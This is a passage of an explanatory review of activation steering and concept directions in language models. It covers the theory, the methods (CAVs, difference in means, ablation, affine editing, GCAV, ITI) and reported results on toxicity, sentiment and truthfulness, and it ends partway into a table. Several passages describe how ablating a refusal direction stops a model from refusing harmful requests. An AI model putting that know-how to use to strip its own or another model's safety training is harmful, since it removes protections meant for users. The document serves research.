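# Concept directions in large language models: controlling output, investigating bias and finding vulnerabilities

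## How concept directions are found and used

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations that tracks how strongly a concept, such as toxicity, gender or refusal, is present in a text. Researchers usually find one by running the model on two contrasting sets of examples and comparing the activations. They can then measure how far a new text lies along the direction, or shift the activations along it while the model runs to change what it writes. Neither step requires retraining. The work has several names, including activation steering, activation engineering and representation engineering, and most of it is recent. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, drew on more than 130 papers and noted that over 100 had appeared within a single year.

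### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Almost all current models do this with a kind of neural network called a transformer. The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

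*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that later work on directions adopted. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, while the other part works on each token's vector separately. At any depth, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

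Steering relies on this additive design. Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream, available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. A researcher who adds a vector at a middle layer changes the stream the same way a layer does, and the rest of the network processes the sum as it would any other activation.

The design also explains why people look for directions rather than single meaningful numbers. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if you rotated the entire stream, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave identically. So the 17th number in the list, for example, has no special significance. If the stream represents gender at all, it may well do so along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates.

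### Why a concept might be a direction

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, and a single activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that scores high on "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak", and perhaps also on "Matterhorn".

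Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that people call the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that the step from "king" to "queen" points in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear formula can predict the value of a concept from the activation, such as whether the output will be in French or English. The third is that adding a vector can switch the output from English to French without changing any other concept.

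The last step of a model's computation shows how these claims hang together. Write λ for the vector that the model has computed for the text so far, and γ(y) for the vector that it stores for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

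log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The odds depend only on how far λ lies along the difference between the two word vectors. If that difference is parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man), and to the difference for every other pair of words that differ only in gender, then the same direction determines the odds for every pair. Park and colleagues proved that such a shared direction gives a linear measurement of the concept. They also proved that moving λ along a matching direction raises the concept's probability without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it. Their proofs apply to the model's final vector, but most steering happens in the middle layers, so in practice the proofs are more a reason to try steering than a guarantee that it will work.

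Nothing in the formula forces the differences to be parallel. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argued that training pushes them that way. In their simplified model of language, each context fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open: "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. Take a pair of words that differ in one concept only, and call the difference between their vectors Δ. Let f₁ be the vector for contexts in which the concept is present and f₀ the vector for contexts in which it is absent. The part of the training loss that concerns this pair is then

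exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀)

Making this small means giving Δ a large positive product with f₁ and a large negative product with f₀. This is a classification problem, and it is the same for every pair of words that differ in the concept, because f₁ and f₀ do not depend on the pair. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated adjustments, moves towards the one direction that separates the two sides by the widest margin, so the differences for all the pairs turn towards a common direction. Jiang and colleagues proved this with the context vectors held fixed, reproduced the effect in simulations, and confirmed some of the theory's predictions on the language model LLaMA-2.

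This makes it reasonable to expect directions, at least for simple binary concepts, but it does not show how many of the concepts people care about are represented this way. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some concepts are linear, from a strong form, in which all of them are, and find much more support for the weak form. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family". The weak form is enough for most practical work, provided that the concept being studied is one of the linear ones.

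### From word vectors to steering vectors

The main parts of the method were in place by 2016, before transformers. Language software of the time commonly used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Earlier researchers had noticed that "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". The team showed that "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

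To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because some words have more than one sense ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). Even so, a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them, and they used it as the gender direction. They then measured where the names of occupations fall between "he" and "she", and found that the positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. Finally, they edited the embedding by taking the vector of each word that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", and subtracting the part that lay along the gender direction. Words like "queen" kept their association with gender.

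*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea of concept directions from fixed word embeddings to neural network activations, which change with context. The experiments used image classifiers. Suppose a user wants to know whether a network relies on stripes when it labels a picture "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish their activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The concept need not be one of the network's own labels, and some experiments used only 30 pictures. For every zebra picture, the team then calculated whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the "zebra" score, and reported the share of pictures for which it would.

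Kim and colleagues also warned that even randomly chosen pictures yield a CAV, because a classifier will draw some boundary through any data it is given. The same problem applies to language models. They therefore retrained each CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures and discarded it unless the scores consistently differed from 0.5. Even a CAV that passes this test can reflect unexpected associations. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

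Early work on steering language models tested whether a single vector could make a frozen model write one particular sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews these experiments, which began in 2019 with LSTMs, an older type of network, and moved in 2022 to GPT-2, a small transformer. The 2022 work introduced the term "steering vector". It also extended the method from sentences to concepts by subtracting the average vector for many negative sentences from the average for many positive ones. Adding the result at a strength of 1.5 turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty", while a strength of 1.0 changed nothing. Steering a sentence of praise in the opposite direction produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter", an early sign that strong enough steering damages the text as well as changing its sentiment.

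Finding those vectors took a slow search, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues avoided in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model once on the prompt "Love" and once on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model read a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced the noise in the vector by using hundreds of varied prompt pairs instead of one.

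### Finding a direction

To find a concept direction, researchers usually write or collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, run the model on all of them, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. Matched pairs work best because they differ only in the concept. A common format is a question with two answers, marked A and B, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. If that answer were always A, the direction would partly represent the letter, so Wehner and colleagues advise shuffling the order of the answers.

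Many teams record activations at the last token, while others average over the whole text. They mostly choose the layer by trying several and keeping the one that works best. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL with a vector for weddings and found that the effect was present from the first layer, grew until the sixth and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

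Two calculations dominate from this point on. The simpler is the difference in means. If μ₊ is the average activation of the texts with the concept and μ₋ the average of the texts without it, then

d = μ₊ − μ₋

and dividing d by its own length, written ‖d‖, gives a unit direction u = d / ‖d‖. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, call this the standard method in modern practice.

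The other calculation is the CAV. Here one trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. A usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an activation h belongs to the group with the concept as

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training finds the vector w and the number b that best fit the examples. The boundary between the groups is the set of activations h where w · h + b = 0. The vector w is perpendicular ("normal") to that boundary, and the CAV is v = w / ‖w‖.

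The two directions can differ because a classifier is trained only to separate the groups. Its normal w therefore gives little weight to coordinates that vary a great deal within each group, even when the group averages differ there, while the difference in means d includes those differences in full. The length of d is also meaningful, since adding d once to the activations of the second group moves their average onto that of the first. The length of w has no such meaning, so anyone steering with it has to find a suitable strength by trial. *Representation Surgery* (2024) gives the difference in means some theoretical support. It shows that, among edits that apply an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) to the activations of one group, the optimal edit in the least-squares sense is a shift by the difference in means. However, Wehner and colleagues report that this shift suits examples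 that lack the concept but can badly degrade performance on examples that already have it.

Both methods also pick up any other difference between the two sets of texts. Park and colleagues observe that if the French texts in a sample were mostly about men, a probe for French could partly become a probe for men. The main protection against this is to pair the texts carefully.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes about the task in reverse: it collects directions first and attaches concepts to them afterwards. The motivation is superposition, the idea that a model packs more features into its activations than the activations have dimensions, so that the features overlap. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination

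h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

with a large dictionary of directions d₁ to dₙ, of which only a few have a nonzero amount a for any given text. Its training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Somebody, these days usually another language model, then inspects the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a name. SAEs need far more data than a difference in means, and nothing guarantees that the dictionary contains the concept one is after. The name can also mislead about the effect. Wehner and colleagues cite evidence that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict what happens when one turns it up.

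It is also possible to train a vector directly for the output that it produces, as Subramani's group did. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only the vector v so as to maximise

log P(desired text | prompt, with v added at the chosen layer)

summed over many examples. Newer versions train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Such vectors aim straight at behaviour, and they do not need inputs that neatly display the concept. They are also the least trustworthy as evidence about what a model represents. In the LSTM experiments, Subramani reports, a trained vector could make the model reproduce a string of up to 28 randomly chosen tokens almost perfectly. No concept corresponds to a random string, so success in forcing an output does not show that the vector stands for anything.

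### Reading and changing activations

Reading an activation h means computing its projection, the component that lies along the concept direction. For a unit direction u, the size of the projection is u · h. A high value suggests that the concept is strongly present, but it does not show that the model uses the concept. This is one reason why researchers who only want to understand a model also intervene on it. If changing the projection changes the output in the expected way, the direction plays some part in producing that output.

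There are three main interventions. Addition shifts the activation by a fixed amount, the steering strength α. Directional ablation removes the projection, setting it to zero. Affine editing sets it to a chosen value m, often the midpoint between the two group means:

m = ½ (u · μ₊ + u · μ₋)

An example with two numbers per activation shows the differences. Suppose the group with the concept has a mean of (4, 1) and the group without it has a mean of (0, 1). The difference in means is (4, 0), the unit direction is (1, 0), and the midpoint along that direction is 2. The table shows the results for an activation at (3, 1), which is closer to the first group, and one at (1, 1), which is closer to the second.

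| Intervention | Formula | (3, 1) becomes | (1, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = −2 | h + αu | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Directional ablation | h − (u · h)u | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Affine editing, m = 2 | h − (u · h)u + mu | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Addition keeps the two activations the same distance apart and pushes the second one past the mean of its own group. Ablation and affine editing both erase the difference between the activations, but they put the result in different places. Ablation has moved the first activation to (0, 1), the mean of the second group. If the groups were texts about men and texts about women, ablation would have made every text look like one about women, whereas the midpoint, 2, favours neither group.

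*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) introduced affine editing under the name affine concept editing. It attributes the problem to ablation's unexamined assumption that a projection is zero when the concept is absent. But most behaviours in a model have a usual level other than "none", and typical activations are often far from zero. Suppose we add 10 to the first coordinate of every activation in the example. The group means become 14 and 10, and the direction stays the same. Affine editing now sets the projection to 12, between the groups. Ablation still sets it to 0, which is ten units from the nearer group's mean and may be a value that ordinary text never produces.

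Real models can break in this way. When Marshall and colleagues ablated a refusal direction in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model rather than a transformer, it produced strings of stray characters. Affine editing of the same model gave coherent text. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that zeroing the projection onto race and gender directions left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

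In their own version of the method, Marshall and colleagues measure from the mean of the group without the behaviour and add α times the whole difference d. Setting α = 0 places the projection at the level of the group without the behaviour, α = 1 at the level of the group with it, and α = ½ at the midpoint. Each value of α gives the same projection for every prompt, whereas with addition the result depends on where the activation started.

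In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) worked out when plain ablation removes every linear trace of a concept while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Ablation along the difference in means does this if the activations have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. Otherwise, the optimal edit has to correct for the mean and the correlations, as a general formula known as LEACE does. However, when Marshall and colleagues tried LEACE on refusal in preliminary experiments, it brought no improvement and often made the results worse.

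The three interventions change only the part of an activation that lies along the concept direction, so the second coordinate stays at 1 throughout the table. They leave another concept's projection unchanged only if its direction is at right angles to the first. Suppose an unrelated concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 on it, which falls to 0.8 after ablation along (1, 0). When a model has more features than dimensions, some overlap of this kind is unavoidable. Park and colleagues also showed that one can change the angles between concepts by stretching the space of context vectors, then compensate in the word vectors so that every predicted probability stays the same. Training alone therefore does not determine which directions are perpendicular.

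### Four uses and one requirement

People use concept directions for four main purposes, with varying reliability. They control generated text, for example by steering it away from toxicity. They try to raise accuracy by pushing activations along a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They investigate bias by measuring how strongly a model represents gender or race, and sometimes remove that information before the model makes a decision. They also look for vulnerabilities. For example, if removing one direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, its safety training has a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

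All four require access to the model's internals. Someone has to record activations to find a direction, and Bartoszcze and colleagues note that interventions need white-box access, meaning the ability to inspect and alter the network. The developer has this access, as does anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights, but a customer using a chat window sees only text. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that someone with the weights can also fold ablation into the model's weight matrices, which makes the edit permanent without adding computation when the model runs.

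## Controlling toxicity, sentiment and topic with concept activation vectors

A CAV gives the direction in which to move a model's activations, but not how far to move them. Steering that is strong enough for an abusive prompt may garble the answer to a polite one, yet most early work used the same strength for both. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed calculating the strength separately for each input. Their method, Generation with Concept Activation Vectors (GCAV), trains a classifier in a few minutes on activations from about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts. It then moves an activation along the classifier's normal only as far as needed to reach a chosen probability.

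### Collecting the examples

To get contrasting activations for toxicity, the team added prefixes that told the model to write either toxic or harmless text. For a topic such as "child", they asked the model questions about children and about a contrasting topic, such as adults. They recorded the activations at every layer and trained a separate logistic regression classifier for each layer, so each layer has its own CAV for the concept.

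GCAV has two versions, which select training examples differently. GCAV-Input labels each activation by the prompt alone, so the activation for a prompt that asks for toxic text is labelled toxic. But the model may refuse or write something mild, and then the label does not match the response. GCAV-Output checks the responses and keeps only the prompts that produced the intended kind of text.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) provides independent evidence that this choice matters. It compared vectors built from different activations while keeping the steering method the same, and success rates changed substantially. The strongest vectors came from activations recorded when the model was about to produce the behaviour. Whether the behaviour already appeared in the source text mattered less. This fits the reasoning behind GCAV-Output, although the results below show that the Output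 version did not perform best in every case.

Neither version protects against accidental differences between the two sets of prompts. In a toy experiment, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) planted an irrelevant topic in the training data, which weakened ordinary steering by 46%. The drop was only 12% with a method that restricts the vector to directions along which the target concept varies and suppresses directions the concept shares with other classes. GCAV has no such filter. For topics and styles, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the 100 prompts, so the sports vector could include phrasing that GPT-4o habitually used for sports but not for other subjects.

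### Calculating the strength

At each layer, the classifier gives an activation e the score w · e + b, which determines the probability of the concept, and the CAV is v = w / ‖w‖. Since w · v = ‖w‖, adding εv to the activation changes the score by ε‖w‖:

w · (e + εv) + b = w · e + b + ε‖w‖

Suppose the aim is to remove toxicity, and the researcher wants the probability to be at most p₀. The score that corresponds to p₀ is s₀ = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)). Setting the right-hand side equal to s₀ and solving for ε gives the smallest change that meets the target:

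ε = (s₀ − b − w · e) / ‖w‖

If the probability is already below p₀, ε is zero and the activation does not change. The same formula also works for adding a concept, but then applies only to activations whose probability is below the target.

If w = (3, 4), b = −1 and the activation e is (1, 1), then w has length 5 and v = (0.6, 0.8). The score is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, so the probability is about 99.8%. For a target probability of 0.5, s₀ is 0 and ε = (0 + 1 − 7) / 5 = −1.2. The new activation is (1, 1) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.28, 0.04), and its score is 0.84 + 0.16 − 1 = 0, which is on the boundary. For two other activations, the table compares calculating ε this way with using a fixed strength of −1.2.

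| Activation | Score before | ε from the formula | Score after | Score after a fixed ε of −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 13 | −2.6 | 0 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −7 |

The fixed strength leaves the first activation clearly on the toxic side and moves the third a long way, though it needed no change. GCAV avoids both errors by giving every activation past the threshold the same projection (here 0.2) and leaving the rest unchanged. This amounts to a one-sided form of affine editing.

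The formula adapts the strength of the push to each input, but researchers still have to tune p₀, which strongly affects the overall strength. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses the same minimal-change rule with targets of 0.0001 for removing a concept and 0.9999 for adding one. In the example above, a target of 0.0001 would raise the size of the push from 1.2 to about 3.0. The calculation guarantees only the classifier's output at that layer, so experiments are needed to determine whether the text becomes less toxic.

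Zhang and colleagues chose which layers to steer by their classifiers' accuracy on held-out examples. To test this method, they steered the sentiment of a chat model at six groups of layers, from 0–5 to 25–30. Steering success peaked after the tenth layer and then declined, and from the fifth layer on it roughly followed the classifiers' accuracy. This is convenient because measuring a classifier's accuracy takes much less computation than generating and scoring thousands of texts.

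### Toxicity

For the toxicity tests, Zhang and colleagues used the 1,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for models to continue, and another 1,000 chosen at random. They tested two models that Meta released in 2023: Llama-2-7b, which was trained only to predict text, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which was trained further to follow instructions and avoid harm. The Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated the toxicity of the continuations.

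The comparison included three other methods. One was a prompt that told the model to avoid toxic language. The second, Arithmetic, is a decoding method that changes the probabilities of the next token but leaves the activations alone. The third, Turner and colleagues' activation addition (ActAdd), adds a vector derived from contrasting prompts at a fixed strength. These are the average scores on the most toxic prompts, with perplexity measured over the prompt and continuation together. Lower is better for toxicity and, with some reservations, for perplexity.

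| Method | Chat model: toxicity | Chat model: perplexity | Base model: toxicity | Base model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.181 | 13.7 | 0.415 | 6.2 |
| Prompt | 0.191 | 60.0 | 0.445 | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 0.163 | 6.8 | 0.214 | 173.9 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 34.1 | 0.403 | 6.6 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 8.2 | 0.349 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 21.3 | 0.396 | 5.5 |

On the chat model, GCAV-Output cut toxicity by about half, while ActAdd cut it by a tenth. The methods ranked similarly on the random prompts, where toxicity fell from 0.096 to 0.062 with GCAV-Output and to 0.085 with ActAdd. Prompting slightly increased toxicity, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the toxic words in the instruction.

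GCAV had little effect on the base model. GCAV-Input reduced its toxicity by 16%, and GCAV-Output, the better version on the chat model, reduced it by only 4%. This may be because the training examples depend on instructions to write toxic or harmless text, and a base model follows instructions poorly. If it writes much the same thing either way, the classifier has little to learn from. Arithmetic had a far lower toxicity score, 0.214, but its replies were often fragments such as "What?" and "Me too", so Zhang and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

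We can't tell from the toxicity scores how much of the gain on the chat model comes from calculating the strength for each input, because GCAV and ActAdd also differ in other ways. GCAV gets its vector from a trained classifier, while ActAdd in its original form gets it by subtraction from a single pair of prompts. A fairer test would steer with the same CAV at the same layers, once with a fixed strength and once with a calculated one. Zhang and colleagues show that the calculated strength tends to be higher for more toxic prompts, but not that this adjustment improves the text.

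The perplexity figures should also be interpreted cautiously. They come from Llama-2-13b-chat, a larger chat model from the same family, and are lower for several steered versions than for the unsteered model. Steering is unlikely to have improved the writing. Bland or repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

### Sentiment

For sentiment, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 negative film reviews, cut each off after 32 tokens, and tried to make the models continue them in a positive tone. On the chat model, an automatic sentiment classifier judged GCAV-Output successful in 55.7% of cases, compared with 52.8% for a prompt, 48.4% for Arithmetic and 42.4% for ActAdd. The prompt gave the lowest perplexity, 2.7 against 5.1.

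On the base model, Arithmetic came first with 49.6%, ahead of GCAV-Output with 48.3%, a prompt with 47.8%, GCAV-Input with 46.9% and ActAdd with 45.5%. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that their method "consistently outperforms the other baselines". Arithmetic would be a poor choice in practice, because its perplexity was again much higher than the others', at 45.4 against 4.0 for GCAV-Output. But GCAV-Output led the plain prompt by only half a percentage point, and chance can easily produce a gap of that size with 1,000 reviews. The comparison also lacks a success rate for the unsteered models, so it is hard to tell how many reviews would have turned positive without steering. The clearest result is GCAV's 13-point lead over ActAdd on the chat model.

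### Topic, style and language

The evidence for steering topic and style consists mostly of selected examples. When Zhang and colleagues asked the chat model to introduce a building, it described a children's museum when steered towards "child", a stadium for "sports" and a film studio for "film". It still refused to explain how to make a bomb under all three, but the topic appeared in the refusal. The sports version declined to explain bombs "or any other dangerous sports equipment". A vector for formality produced an introduction that was polite at first but then begged, "Please, please, please, give me the honor to assist you". These examples show that the vectors have a recognisable effect, but not how often steering works or how often it makes the answer worse.

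Huang and Wang (2025) tested the method's limits by trying many more concepts in *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors*, a study for the ICLR conference's blog track. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained each CAV on 50 instructions of each kind. A Python vector led the model to include code in answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Vectors for joke-telling, childishness and a fairy-tale style also worked well.

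One French vector came from contrasting English instructions with the same instructions plus a request to answer in French. Another came from contrasting English instructions with their French translations. Both classifiers were accurate, but the vector from the translations worked better. The other often left English in the answers. Steering toward Arabic was unstable with both methods. The model sometimes replied at length in Indonesian, Spanish, Italian or Russian, and stronger steering did not reliably return it to Arabic.

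Some vectors failed even though their classifiers had high test accuracy. Huang and Wang could not get the model to repeat every word twice, add a particular emoticon or adopt a new name. However, when the prompt explicitly asked for repetition or the emoticon, steering against that behaviour stopped the model from producing it. The blog post concludes that CAVs suit the overall style of a text and not short pieces of knowledge. The failures also suggest caution in choosing layers by classifier accuracy, which shows that a concept is readable at a layer but not that steering there will produce it.

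The conference abstract also says that the technique improves code generation, but the post offers little evidence for this. Its authors say they lack broader experiments on coding tasks, and in one of their examples the unsteered answer was more comprehensive.

### Steering several concepts at once

A user may want text that is formal, positive and about sports. Unless the CAVs for these concepts are at right angles, adding one also changes the scores for the others, so GCAV calculates their strengths together instead of separately. It uses a standard numerical optimiser to find the set of strengths with the smallest total size that meets every probability target.

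For example, suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and that each projection has to rise by 2. Calculating the strengths separately gives 2 for each, but adding both vectors then raises each projection by 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. Solving for them jointly gives 1.25 for each, since 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 2. If the first projection has to rise by 2 and the second has to fall by 2, the strengths become 5 and −5, because the directions overlap and the two changes partly cancel. Raising one concept while lowering a similar one can therefore require changes large enough to damage the text, even when both targets are modest.

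Zhang and colleagues tested control of several concepts at once on the chat model by raising the strength of "sports" while holding those of formality and sentiment fixed. With GCAV, the text became more about sports, and the other two measures stayed fairly stable, even improving slightly. With ActAdd, the topic hardly changed, while formality and sentiment fluctuated considerably. The test covered only one combination of concepts and relied on automatic classifiers for scoring, including a topic classifier trained on Twitter posts. Huang and Wang caution that applying several CAVs in turn, instead of solving for them together, can make the probabilities oscillate without settling.

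Other teams have tried different ways to prevent the interference. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) trains the vectors to be close to perpendicular and adds gates that activate only the most relevant ones. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) follows the gradients of a non-linear model instead of adding fixed vectors.

Simple addition may be enough if each vector is added at its own layer. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Vectors for language worked best in earlier layers and a vector for conciseness in the middle ones. Adding each at its best layer could produce short answers in the target language, but the combination became less reliable in later layers, where the two directions were more alike. However,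 one German answer that the paper lists as a success contains the ungrammatical phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit".

### Other ways to adapt the strength

Theory supports the idea that the best strength depends on the input. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than those that belong to it, so over some range of strengths the concept is prominent but the output is not yet limited to a few words. Where the peak falls depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

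The published rule closest to GCAV's is MERA, from *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025). It also scales the change to the activation with a linear probe's output, and it makes no change when a confident correction isn't possible. GCAV makes the smallest change that reaches a target, whereas the method in *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest change that keeps the activation within the range typical of texts with the desired behaviour. That range covers the 95% of example activations closest to their centre, after adjusting for how much they vary in each direction.

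Vogels and colleagues compared the methods on six models and seven datasets, mostly classification and multiple-choice tasks. The average steering score across the models was about 0.38 for their method, 0.32 for MERA and 0.20 for the better of two fixed strengths. Adapting the strength helped in these tests, although tasks that need only one correct token are a poor measure of the quality of longer text.

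The advantage was smaller when Apple researchers tested toxicity. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) tuned each method to minimize toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 3%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 29.4% of answers were toxic without steering, 14.2% with a fixed-strength difference in means and 15.3% with MERA, which uses a rule much like GCAV's. On two smaller models, MERA and the fixed strength were within half a percentage point of each other.

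Their own method, DSAS, did better, reaching 9.8% on the same model when they added it to the fixed-strength vector. DSAS trains a logistic probe to distinguish toxic text from ordinary text, then multiplies the steering strength by the probe's probability of toxicity at each token and layer, so toxic tokens are steered at nearly full strength and ordinary ones hardly at all. In one demonstration, the team steered a model away from bananas and prompted it with "Once upon a time". With a fixed-strength difference-in-means vector, the model ended up writing computer code. With DSAS added, it told a story about an old man, much as the unsteered model did.

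*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) is more selective still, choosing which individual numbers (coordinates) in the activation to change. It skips any coordinate that does not reliably separate toxic from harmless text, and any whose current value already looks harmless. On Gemma-3 4B, under the same kind of limit on side effects, toxicity fell from 6.52% without steering to 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with this selection added. The gain on Qwen-3 1.7B was smaller, from 4.06% with DSAS to 2.32%. These results are a little surprising, since a transformer's basic design does not give individual coordinates their own meaning.

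The direction can also depend on the input. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of directions for one concept and uses the one that best matches the current activation. On a benchmark of truthful and informative answers, this improved on the best single direction by an average of 9.9%.

A much simpler alternative is to stop steering early. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. On OLMo 3 7B, they compared this with constant steering, gradually fading strengths and two adaptive rules, DAS and ACT, on tasks that included sentiment and politeness. The other methods sometimes gave stronger control, but none consistently improved on the short intervention in both control and general ability. DAS also steers mostly near the start of the answer, so adaptive rules may work partly because they leave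 most of the text alone, which a fixed cutoff does without a formula.

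## Raising accuracy on truthfulness and mathematics

Steering a model to be formal or polite makes it write in a way it already could. Accuracy is harder to improve, because a vector added to the activations contains no facts or worked solutions. It can help only if the model has some knowledge or skill that it fails to use when it answers. Training can also add abilities that the model lacked. Researchers have used steering both to raise accuracy and to find out whether a given kind of training adds new abilities or elicits existing ones.

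### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to raise truthfulness with concept directions. It mainly tests LLaMA-7B, a Meta model trained only to predict text, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations told true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's rate of giving true answers. This gap overstates the probes' advantage, since guessing would already give them 50%, but it suggested that the activations contained information the model was not using in its answers.

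Their method, ITI, acts on attention heads. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each computes a small vector that it contributes to the residual stream. The team joined every question to its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs, and recorded each head's output at the last token. They trained one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for a head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time.

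The probes' accuracy gives a ranking of the heads, and ITI steers only those at the top. If a selected head's output is x, the method replaces it with

x + ασu

where u is the direction from false answers towards true ones, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along u, and α is a strength shared by all the heads. The factor σ fits the push to each head's own scale. With α = 15, a head with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves by 1.5, and one with a standard deviation of 0.4 moves by 6. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and α = 15 after trying various combinations on a tenth of the questions. The push is the same for every prompt and token, so a developer can fold it into the model's weights, as with ablation.

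The team also compared directions and found that the one that best separated true from false answers, the probe's normal vector, was not the best for steering. Their main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model cannot score well by declining to answer. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's normal vector, and 42.3% with the difference in means.

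The table below gives the main results. The methods tested on LLaMA-7B used 5% of the questions as training data, while the tests on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, used half. Few-shot prompting means putting example questions with true answers into the prompt.

| Model and method | True | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
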